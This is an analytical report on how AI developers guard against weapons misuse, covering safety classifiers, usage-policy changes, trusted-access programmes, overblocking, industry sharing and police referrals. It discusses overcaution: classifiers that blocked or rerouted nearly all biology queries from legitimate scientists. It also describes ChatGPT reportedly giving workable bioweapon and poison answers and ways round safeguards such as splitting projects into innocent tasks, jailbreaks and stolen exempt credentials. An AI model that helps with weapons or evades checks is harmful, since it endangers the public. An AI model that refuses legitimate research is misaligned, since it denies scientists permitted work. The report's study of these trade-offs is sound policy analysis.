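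Anthropic announced the classifiers without giving an attack success rate or a false positive rate, both of which it had published for its biological and chemical classifiers. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether the new classifiers would have stopped the requests that the Yemeni group got through. Anthropic also didn't say when it began work on the classifiers or when it released them. The drone team started its project in mid-May 2026 and the classifiers were in place by 10 September, but we can't tell from these dates how long the fix took, because an earlier case may have prompted the work.

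### From known weapons to dual-use biology

Anthropic already had classifiers for biology, so it changed how much they block. In 2025, the company aimed them mostly at content that could help novices recreate known biological weapons, because its evaluations of models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had convinced it that these models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

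This is compatible with Anthropic's decision to turn on stronger protections for Opus 4. A model may explain established knowledge to a beginner long before it can contribute anything new to an expert's work. As long as only beginners stood to gain much, the company could let specialists ask difficult questions about subjects outside the known weapons.

Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for its newer models and it can't give the same assurance about them. It therefore launched recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biological research.

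The wider scope requires a different kind of judgement. A classifier meant to stop novices can concentrate on a limited number of known weapons, but one meant to stop an expert from creating something new has to recognise dangerous research by what the research might produce.

Anthropic therefore attributes the wider restrictions to a finding about what its models can do, not to the scientists in its five biological cases. Two of those cases came to light in May 2026, the month before Fable 5 was released, but the influenza case can't have been the original cause of the broader blocking on stronger models. Anthropic says its classifiers had already confined that researcher to its weakest models, so at least some of the blocking must have been in place before the investigation ended.

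Anthropic doesn't say whether the five cases later changed which subjects the classifiers cover. Coverage also differs among recent models, since the orthopoxvirus grant application got through on Opus 5.

With conventional weapons, Anthropic found the misuse before it announced the classifiers. In biology, it widened the restrictions because it could no longer rule out a serious risk, without waiting for proof that someone had tried to make a weapon. Acting earlier in biology is reasonable if a single biological attack could kill far more people than a drone or a rocket. But it leaves the company with less evidence about which research real offenders would want help with, so it has to block more broadly.

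### How the weapons clauses changed

Usage policies change less often than classifiers, and their wording is public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, had one general clause on weapons. It prohibited users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to harm or kill people.

The revision that took effect on 15 September 2025 was more specific. It named high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons, and it also covered ways of delivering weapons and attempts to get around the regulations on acquiring them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* preserves this wording, which was in force until the next revision.

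Anthropic didn't mention the weapons clause in its post about this revision, as *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* pointed out at the time. The omission is informative because in the same post Anthropic did connect another change, its new rules on cyber attacks, to risks described in its March 2025 threat report. For weapons, it gave only the general reasons that applied to the whole revision. The new clause followed the stronger protections introduced with Opus 4 in May and covered many of the same weapons, so the two may well be connected, but Anthropic didn't say so.

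The 2025 clause was also narrower in one respect. The 2024 version prohibited marketing and distributing weapons, while the 2025 version prohibited acquiring them illegally. A licensed gun shop that wanted help with an advertisement would have had more trouble under the 2024 wording. This change probably did not come from a misuse investigation.

The next revision took effect on 12 November 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the clause now names the software that guides and controls weapons, the parts they need to function, and the arming of drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*, a Russian-language article that cites The Verge, Anthropic gave a reason this time, saying that people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to develop control software for weapons.

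That account is second-hand, but the text of the policy makes it much more convincing than the dates alone would. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now names targeting, fire control, engagement and the integration of weapons onto drones. The air-defence project involved targeting, the torpedo project involved fire control, and the Russian team wanted to arm drones.

The clause fits the other two cases less well. It prohibits evading export controls to acquire or transfer weapons, but the procurement manager wanted goods such as magnetometers and oxygen systems, which also have civilian uses. Another part of the policy prohibits breaking the law in general. Collecting public information about a microwave weapon isn't clearly weapons development either. As in the toxin cases, Anthropic can still ban such users for accessing Claude from an unsupported country.

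The company didn't need the new wording to ban the weapons developers either, since both earlier versions prohibited designing weapons. The longer clause presumably helps in borderline cases. A programmer who writes a targeting module might argue that this isn't designing a weapon, and the new wording rules that argument out. It also gives staff clearer categories for writing classifier rules and reviewing accounts.

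The 2026 policy also prohibits modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to adjust their lethality, transmissibility, virulence or resistance to medical countermeasures. The 2025 clause mentioned modifications only in connection with weapons and their precursors. The new wording closely matches the chikungunya grant application, which concerned transmission and escape from the immune system. But the explanation reported by The Insider was about weapons software, so the biological change has no stated cause.

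Read literally, this rule would also cover a scientist who weakens a virus to make a vaccine, because that adjusts its virulence. The rule appears under a heading about developing weapons, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't mean to cover such work, but a researcher still has to rely on the company's interpretation.

OpenAI, by contrast, explained a January 2024 policy change by citing a use it wanted to permit, and named no misuse. Its policy had banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. Biddle (2024) reported in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* that the company had removed the second ban. The ban on weapons development remained. A spokesperson, quoted in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording*, said the old wording had left it unclear whether beneficial national security work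 was allowed, such as a project with DARPA, a US military research agency, to protect open-source software.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in effect from 29 October 2025, prohibits weapons "development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, CBRN weapons and explosives. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) keeps the same wording. The company publishes a list of revisions with a short reason for each, and none of the reasons is a case of weapons misuse.

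| In effect | Developer | Change to the weapons rules | Stated reason | Finding named as cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Ban on military uses removed, ban on weapons development kept | Clarity about national security work | No |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | CBRN weapons, high-yield explosives and delivery added | General reasons for the whole revision | No |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Ban on developing, procuring or using weapons, both conventional and CBRN | One policy for all products | No |
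| November 2026 | Anthropic | Weapons software, armed drones and altered biological agents added | Repeated attempts to develop weapons software | Yes, for software |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Weapons clause unchanged, approval rules for national security set out | Adoption of existing principles | No |

OpenAI's clause is so broad that it already covers guidance software, armed drones and the purchase of parts for a weapon, so a new case may not require new wording. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI learns less from misuse. Anthropic's longer clause gives customers more detail about what is forbidden, but the company has to revise it when people find a use that it doesn't clearly include.

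### Who gets an exception

Access rules can change what a person may do with a model even when the weapons clause stays the same. Anthropic lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a similar programme for cyber security. It can also agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the harm.

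OpenAI requires customers to get its review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It may also grant exceptions to other restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception applies only to that partner and use. National security customers must keep human judgement and accountability in decisions about the use of force.

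None of these conditions has been publicly linked to a named misuse case. One of the most disputed came out of contract talks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (27 February 2026) that months of negotiations with the US Department of War had reached an impasse over two uses of Claude it wanted to exclude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded to the impasse by saying he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

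This condition did not come from the Russian drone swarm case, because the drone team didn't start until mid-May. The two could seem connected because the swarm's software was meant to kill without a human decision.

The rules on resellers are harder to explain. In 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from giving access to people in unsupported locations. The 2026 policy also prohibits unauthorised resale in general, and mentions services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. The operator of the chikungunya platform had returned through such subscriptions, and a reseller was behind the orthopoxvirus application, so the new rule would fit both cases.

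The rule could equally be a response to illicit distillation. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A company that wanted to stop competitors from copying its models would have good reason to write the same rule even without a case of a virologist using a reseller.

OpenAI introduced a similar condition in November 2026, requiring approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. Most of the new detail in that revision concerns using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, so OpenAI more likely added the approval rule to prevent copying than to prevent weapons misuse, although the rule could help against both.

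## What do tighter safeguards cost legitimate users?

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot has no interest in weapons, so most of the people stopped by even an accurate classifier are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Sharma and colleagues' system flagged 0.38% of live traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million, and that the successor Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million.

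Suppose ten of the million exchanges are truly harmful and the classifier catches all ten. (The ten are invented, because nobody knows the real number.)

share of flags that are false = (all flags – harmful exchanges caught) / all flags

Per million exchanges, the newer system flags 500, of which 490 (98%) are harmless. The older one flags 3,800, of which 3,790 (99.7%) are harmless. The newer system interrupts 3,300 fewer exchanges, but a person it flags is still almost certainly innocent, so a single flag is a weak reason to ban anyone. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag only 20 exchanges per million and still catch all ten harmful ones.

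Anthropic describes both rates as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts refusals among all queries. The two measures would give almost the same number because so few exchanges are harmful. But neither rate is based on people checking which flags were wrong.

The two-stage cascade had the lowest flag rate in the paper, at 0.036% of traffic. The final system that replaced it uses much less compute but flags about 140 more exchanges per million.

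### Why biologists bear most of the cost

The average false positive rate across all traffic doesn't show which users get blocked. Suppose 1% of the million exchanges concern advanced biology or chemistry, and all 490 false flags fall on those 10,000. The false positive rate for those exchanges is then 4.9%. A virologist who sends 40 such requests a day would be wrongly blocked about twice a day, even though users who ask only about other subjects would never be.

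There is some evidence that errors concentrate on scientific requests. Anthropic tuned its probe and its separate classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chatbot conversations, 0.1%, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. In the company's 2025 test, retraining on new attacks also raised false positives on hard biology questions.

In many fields, a classifier can look for a harmful product or a stated purpose, but this is harder in biology because protective and harmful work often use the same materials, methods and vocabulary. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked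 every request about isolating toxins would also block work like this.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that attackers can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking tasks. Legitimate projects consist of such tasks too, so a classifier that flags them more readily will also block more scientists doing legitimate work.

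### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a very high false positive rate when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifier blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at first, according to HLTH (2026), and Opus 5 by August. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting, which also affected chemistry and cyber security queries.

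Anthropic said it had known the blocks would frustrate legitimate users. Its alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including people who never ask about biology, for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

Passing a question to another model hurts the user less than refusing it. A student who asks how cells divide will get a good answer from Opus 5, but a professional may have chosen Fable 5 because the older model wasn't good enough.

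The August update, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helped people with everyday questions. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more support. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". If the original classifier diverted 95 of every 100 biology questions, an 85% cut would still leave about 14 diverted, and professionals would presumably ask a large share of those.

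The 95 is an assumption, because Anthropic published the size of the reduction but not the share of questions affected before or after it. It also didn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the update a careful bet, but outsiders can't check how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

Later test results differ widely depending on the questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 left many harmless and borderline biology questions unanswered. Anthropic's own results suggest that safeguards hinder science as a whole much less. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, on a test of scientific research tasks. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The two findings are compatible if few of the research tasks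 involved restricted biology. Fable's safeguards might greatly limit its use to a virologist even though they would barely affect a physicist.

These results don't show whether blocked answers delay research. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that some companies' policies limit how quickly the public can get AI agents that use biological tools. But nobody appears to have published a count of projects that a block delayed or ended, so the harm to science is plausible but largely unmeasured.

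### What happens after a wrong block

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says that the filters may inadvertently flag normal content. A blocked user can complain, which may improve the classifier for everyone, or apply for an exemption. An exemption helps a laboratory that expects to ask similar questions for years, but is of little use to a student with one blocked question. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people appeal, how many succeed or how long they wait.

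Wrong blocks should also help the company repair the classifier. Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of the 500 flagged exchanges from the earlier example. About four are harmful, and 40 come from nurses asking about the side effects of vaccines. Policy staff add vaccine side effects to the rules on what is permitted, and engineers retrain the classifier on paired examples, as in the bookshop case. If the repair works completely, it removes about 100 of the 490 false flags without letting requests through just because they mention a vaccine.

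Fable 5's August update followed part of this process. Anthropic wrote new rules that described harmless uses in detail and created new training data based on them. It also invited users to keep sending feedback, but it doesn't say whether it used any blocked exchanges as training examples or whether complaints determined which rules it rewrote.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* lists two possible future improvements, training data that better represents live traffic and targeted examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. This suggests that the classifiers of late 2025 learned little directly from real users' blocked questions. Public evidence shows that companies correct overblocking by changing rules and synthetic examples, but not that they routinely train on individual false positives.

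A company has good reasons to be careful here. A blocked question may contain a patient's details or an unpublished discovery, and under zero data retention the company can't keep the question. Attackers could plant harmful requests among the complaints. An expert has to decide whether a virology question was harmless, which takes longer than labelling a nurse's question about side effects.

Complaints are also a biased sample. A scientist who is blocked twice may switch to another company's model without reporting either block, so complaints could fall because users have left.

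### Who gets fewer restrictions

Companies accommodate professionals mainly through trusted access. In May 2025, Anthropic exempted some manually vetted users from its real-time classifiers. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program makes a smaller exception, offering Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. The programme lets select institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out contract terms for organisations that want to use its general models. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching, but customers may use the models only for the work described in their application.

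OpenAI's third route is GPT-Rosalind, its line of life sciences models, which it launched for selected business customers in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants had to be working to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get access since September.

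| Programme | Who can get access | What changes | Published conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals at vetted organisations | Safeguards more permissive for biology | For Mythos, 30-day data retention by default |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers | Help with weaponisation stays blocked, close monitoring |
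| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | General models available for approved biology research | Insider-risk controls, 24-hour notice of misuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Specialist models for life sciences | Legitimate research, strong security and governance |

Mythos 5.2 and GPT-Rosalind-6 share their weights with public models, so both companies can give approved scientists their best capabilities without training separate models.

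The published conditions differ more than the products do. OpenAI's contract makes customers responsible for much of the supervision. They must name someone to watch for insider threats, review who has access, and report any suspected misuse or theft of access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the terms don't mention a way to appeal.

Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 puts more emphasis on the company's own monitoring. Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default for Mythos models. Some cyber security customers can keep an existing zero-retention arrangement until the planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is available. The page lists no such exception for life scientists.

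Vetting is likely to favour large institutions. A drug company already has a security department and lawyers who can complete the forms, while a small vaccine laboratory may have neither, even if its work is just as useful. OpenAI has partly addressed the cost, though not necessarily the paperwork. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme covers the cost of access for selected developers and government partners who work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

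### Stolen credentials and wrong approvals

An attacker with an exempt account needs no jailbreak and so avoids the loss of answer quality that jailbreaks can cause. In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered two ways an attacker might gain access to such an account: being approved as a trusted customer or stealing a real customer's API key.

Each additional exempt user creates another opportunity for credential theft. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each exempt user has a 0.1% chance of having a credential stolen in a year, independent of the others. With 300 users, the chance of at least one theft is 1 – 0.999^300, or about 26%. With 10,000 users, the number Anthropic had agreed to at one life sciences company, the chance is more than 99.99%, and the expected number of thefts is ten. Most thieves probably want free computing or company secrets rather than a weapon, but a company with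 thousands of exempt users should still plan for stolen credentials instead of assuming it can prevent every theft.

Anthropic considered this route to misuse unlikely because it monitors trusted customers' use, looks for leaked keys and requires good security. These measures should work best when a thief behaves differently from the real user. For example, someone in another country who suddenly starts asking beginner's questions through a virologist's account is easy to notice.

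A wrongly approved customer is harder to detect. Their traffic can match the approved project from the first day, and no one will report a stolen key. OpenAI requires customers to report misuse, which helps if one employee of an honest organisation misuses the model, but not if the organisation lied on its application. In that case, OpenAI needs its own monitoring and a limit on what trusted users can get. It still blocks weaponisation even for them, which provides that limit if its systems can recognise weaponisation in an expert's work.

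Exemptions can also strengthen safeguards for everyone else. Legitimate users who can apply for an exemption have less reason to look for jailbreaks, as Anthropic argued in 2025. That argument was weaker when Fable 5 launched, because many more people had an innocent reason to try to get around the classifier.

### How much overblocking is worth it?

Anthropic argues for caution because wrongly blocking a request usually wastes someone's time, while help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. It says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and it cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

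A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose each false block costs its user $50 in lost time, and a biological attack would cause $1 trillion of damage. The 490 false blocks then cost $24,500 in total, or $2,450 for each of the ten harmful exchanges stopped. Stopping one of those exchanges is worth that much if it lowers the chance of an attack by about one in 400 million.

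But this reasoning could justify blocking almost anything, since nobody can show that a risk is smaller than that. It also counts only wasted time, not the value of the blocked work. If a useful medicine or vaccine would be worth $1 trillion to society, a one-in-20-billion chance that a false block prevents it adds $50 to the cost of that block. Nobody can estimate either probability reliably, so developers can't use this calculation to decide how much to block.

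If another model answers equally well, a block gives little protection, and the company that blocked the request can no longer see what the user is doing. The operator of the chikungunya platform sent blocked questions to other companies' models. SecureBio's results for xAI's Grok 4.7 show that a frustrated biologist could also switch to a less guarded model, but they don't measure how many have done so.

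If Fable is much more capable than the alternatives, blocking it hinders both attackers and scientists more. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it is. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risk, even though the company's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence.

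Anthropic also has commercial reasons to block fewer requests. It has built a biology laboratory and plans to run drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company is always balancing better models for medicine against the need to limit risk.

Blocking nearly all biology was a defensible way to launch Fable 5, because Anthropic narrowed the block within about two months and most users still got an answer from another model. A lasting block is harder to defend for researchers who work on vaccines or antidotes. How much the safeguards hinder these researchers depends mainly on how quickly they can get through vetting, and neither company appears to publish its approval times or rejection rates.

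## Who else is told, and what can outsiders check?

A company that finds a jailbreak or bans an offender often has information that other companies or the authorities could use. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a person banned from one service can sign up for another. But the company usually decides whom to tell.

### What companies tell each other

Several of the largest developers belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They share it privately, so outsiders can't see how often one company's warning has led another to change a safeguard.

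A general description of a jailbreak is fairly safe to share, but engineers at another company may need days to work out whether their model has the same weakness. With the actual prompt, they could test their model in minutes and generate variations for retraining, but every copy of the prompt could leak. The offender's identity would help another company search for linked accounts, but sharing it raises privacy problems and can spread any mistakes the first company made. For example, a shared warning about the reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application could have cut its other customers off from several services at once.

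Competition is another obstacle. A company that reports a weakness in its own product gives its rivals something to use against it and lets them benefit from its investigators' work. But the company can also gain from sharing, because it sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models, as Anthropic found with the chikungunya platform.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a non-profit with more than 35 member technology companies, faces the same problem with terrorists and violent extremists. In a report published in December 2025, its AI working group found that misuse often begins with signals that look harmless in isolation and frequently involves several services (GIFCT, 2025). The group rated CBRN attack planning as less likely than other extremist uses of AI, but more harmful.

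GIFCT plans a shared portal where members can follow trends, exchange threat indicators and test their models on the same scenarios. Later, it wants to trace how coordinated campaigns move between services without identifying the people involved. The first trials would focus on propaganda and recruitment, so they may do little about weapons. According to the report, legal and privacy constraints are also likely, and few small firms are likely to take part, which is a serious gap because offenders look for the least protected service. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part in GIFCT's working groups that year, but OpenAI isn't listed as a participant.

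Companies find it easier to cooperate against illegal images than against conversations about weapons. Software can reduce a known image to a short digital fingerprint, which other companies can use to find copies without having the original. This doesn't work well for conversations because the wording varies.

Companies could share a classifier instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detection tool in November 2026, and The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that selected organisations can use it for free. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). A shared weapons classifier could save small companies the cost of building their own. But anyone with access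 could practise attacks on it, so its owner would have to vet users and monitor their use.

### A classifier built with a nuclear agency

The people who know best which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous can't tell a private company everything they know, because much of it is classified. Anthropic got around this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had called on the department to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

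NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

For its part, Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, which are private, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

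Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. These figures reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, and its mistakes came to 3.8% of the total. If *p* is the harmful share, then:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

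Out of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Getting all 80 harmless prompts right is encouraging, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. At that error rate, most flags in real use would be false because harmful requests are so rare.

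The artificial prompts were also clearly one kind or the other, and real conversations turned out to be messier. By 21 August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

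The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the prompts were deliberately alarming, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles disguised requests. Anthropic's account includes no detection rate or false positive rate for live traffic.

Still, outside experts checked the classifier's judgements, which is unusual. They checked them only on artificial prompts, and the public can't see the indicators. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The approach is easier to share than the indicators, which Anthropic presumably can't release without the agency's consent.

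### When a company tells the police

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025, and ChatGPT gave detailed, workable answers. OpenAI banned the users but didn't alert the authorities.

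The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies and people who study biological weapons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons and that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals would block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

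It is unclear how many of these people meant harm. Pearl reads the Journal's article as describing ordinary users, not red-teamers. The Romanian news agency Mediafax mentions similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and says it wasn't clear whether they were real attempts to make weapons or tests of what the models could do. But one ChatGPT user reportedly asked how to make a poison and wrote something about killing their parents. OpenAI banned that account too, without telling the police.

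OpenAI replied that it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. That test suits a planned shooting better than a biological weapon. If a novice needs months to make a weapon, the danger isn't imminent when they ask their first questions, and by the time it is, they may have stopped using the model. An early report would let the police look for evidence the company can't see, such as purchases or previous threats.

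But reporting everyone who asks about poisons would send the police to crime writers, students and worried parents. In summer 2025, OpenAI's staff argued about where to set the threshold for reporting users, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises another Journal investigation. The company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, but its investigators wanted to refer far more. Its lawyers argued for more privacy, and the company says an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

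In one case, a user's descriptions of gun violence alarmed OpenAI staff, who wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. In February 2026, the same user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised, and the company says it would now refer such an account to the police.

OpenAI's published rule has also changed. In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published on 28 April 2026, says the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. Staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing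 of an attack. OpenAI kept the word "imminent", however, and repeated that test in its reply to the Journal in July.

On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make at least 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. OpenAI could therefore probably have reported a few hundred cases involving biological weapons and poisons over a year, so the number of cases alone is a weak reason for not reporting them.

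The increase could reflect the new rule, more users, better detection or more dangerous behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that it gave no baseline. The total doesn't show how many referrals involved weapons, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

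In the same announcement, OpenAI tightened some of its safeguards against conventional weapons. ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions seem harmless, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. It will also tell all users less about the weapons used in past mass attacks and how the attackers got them, even if the details are available elsewhere online. These limits apply no matter why someone asks, so they will also affect historians and people who work to prevent violence.

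ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to the French-language article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

### What the law requires

US federal law doesn't generally require AI companies to tell the authorities about users who ask for help with weapons, but it does require online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Companies can therefore report suspected crimes in large numbers when the law clearly defines what they must report, although an illegal image is easier to define than a suspicious question about chemistry.

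Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. They also agree to keep their safety documents up to date and, with some exceptions, to let independent evaluators test their models.

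California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

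The EU and Californian definitions of an incident depend mostly on harm that has already happened. Neither law would normally require a company to report a user who asked about a poison, lost their account and did nothing more, or a jailbreak that a bounty hunter found and nobody misused. Neither law sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, so a developer could meet its reporting deadlines and still take months to fix a weakness.

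Lawsuits may force companies to disclose more. The province of British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the police and asked for the release of the conversation logs. If a court orders this, people outside the company could compare its account with what the user and ChatGPT wrote. But a lawsuit can take years, covers only the events in dispute, and usually comes after someone has been hurt.

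### What outsiders can check

How much an outsider can check depends on who holds the evidence.

| Claim | Who can check it now | What they still can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company changed its usage policy | Anyone who compares the two versions | What prompted the change |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Testers with ordinary accounts | How it responds to attacks they haven't tried |
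| A classifier resists skilled attackers | Government and other testers with special access | How well later versions resist |
| The company banned a weapons developer | The banned user, and any authorities the company told | What other evidence the company has |
| The company repaired a jailbreak quickly | The person who reported it | How long other repairs took |

Threat reports are especially hard to check. Readers of Anthropic's September 2026 report can't see the conversations, so they have to trust the company's judgement of what each user wanted, how much Claude helped, and whether the bans worked. Anthropic has an interest in these judgements, because a dramatic case makes its investigators look effective and a low estimate of Claude's contribution makes the model look safer. The report may still be accurate, and it includes some unflattering details, such as how quickly banned users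 returned.

Developers have good reasons to withhold names and methods. A named scientist could lose their career over a legitimate project, and publicity could warn suspects that the police are investigating them. Explaining exactly how investigators linked two accounts would help the next offender avoid the same mistakes. A complete transcript could also contain the dangerous answer that the safeguard should have blocked. These are reasons to keep the material from the public, but they don't rule out letting a vetted outsider read it in private.

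California's law lets a company remove passages from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the company must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the complete version for five years. Officials could later compare the two versions if they have the authority to demand the original. The rule doesn't cover voluntary threat reports.

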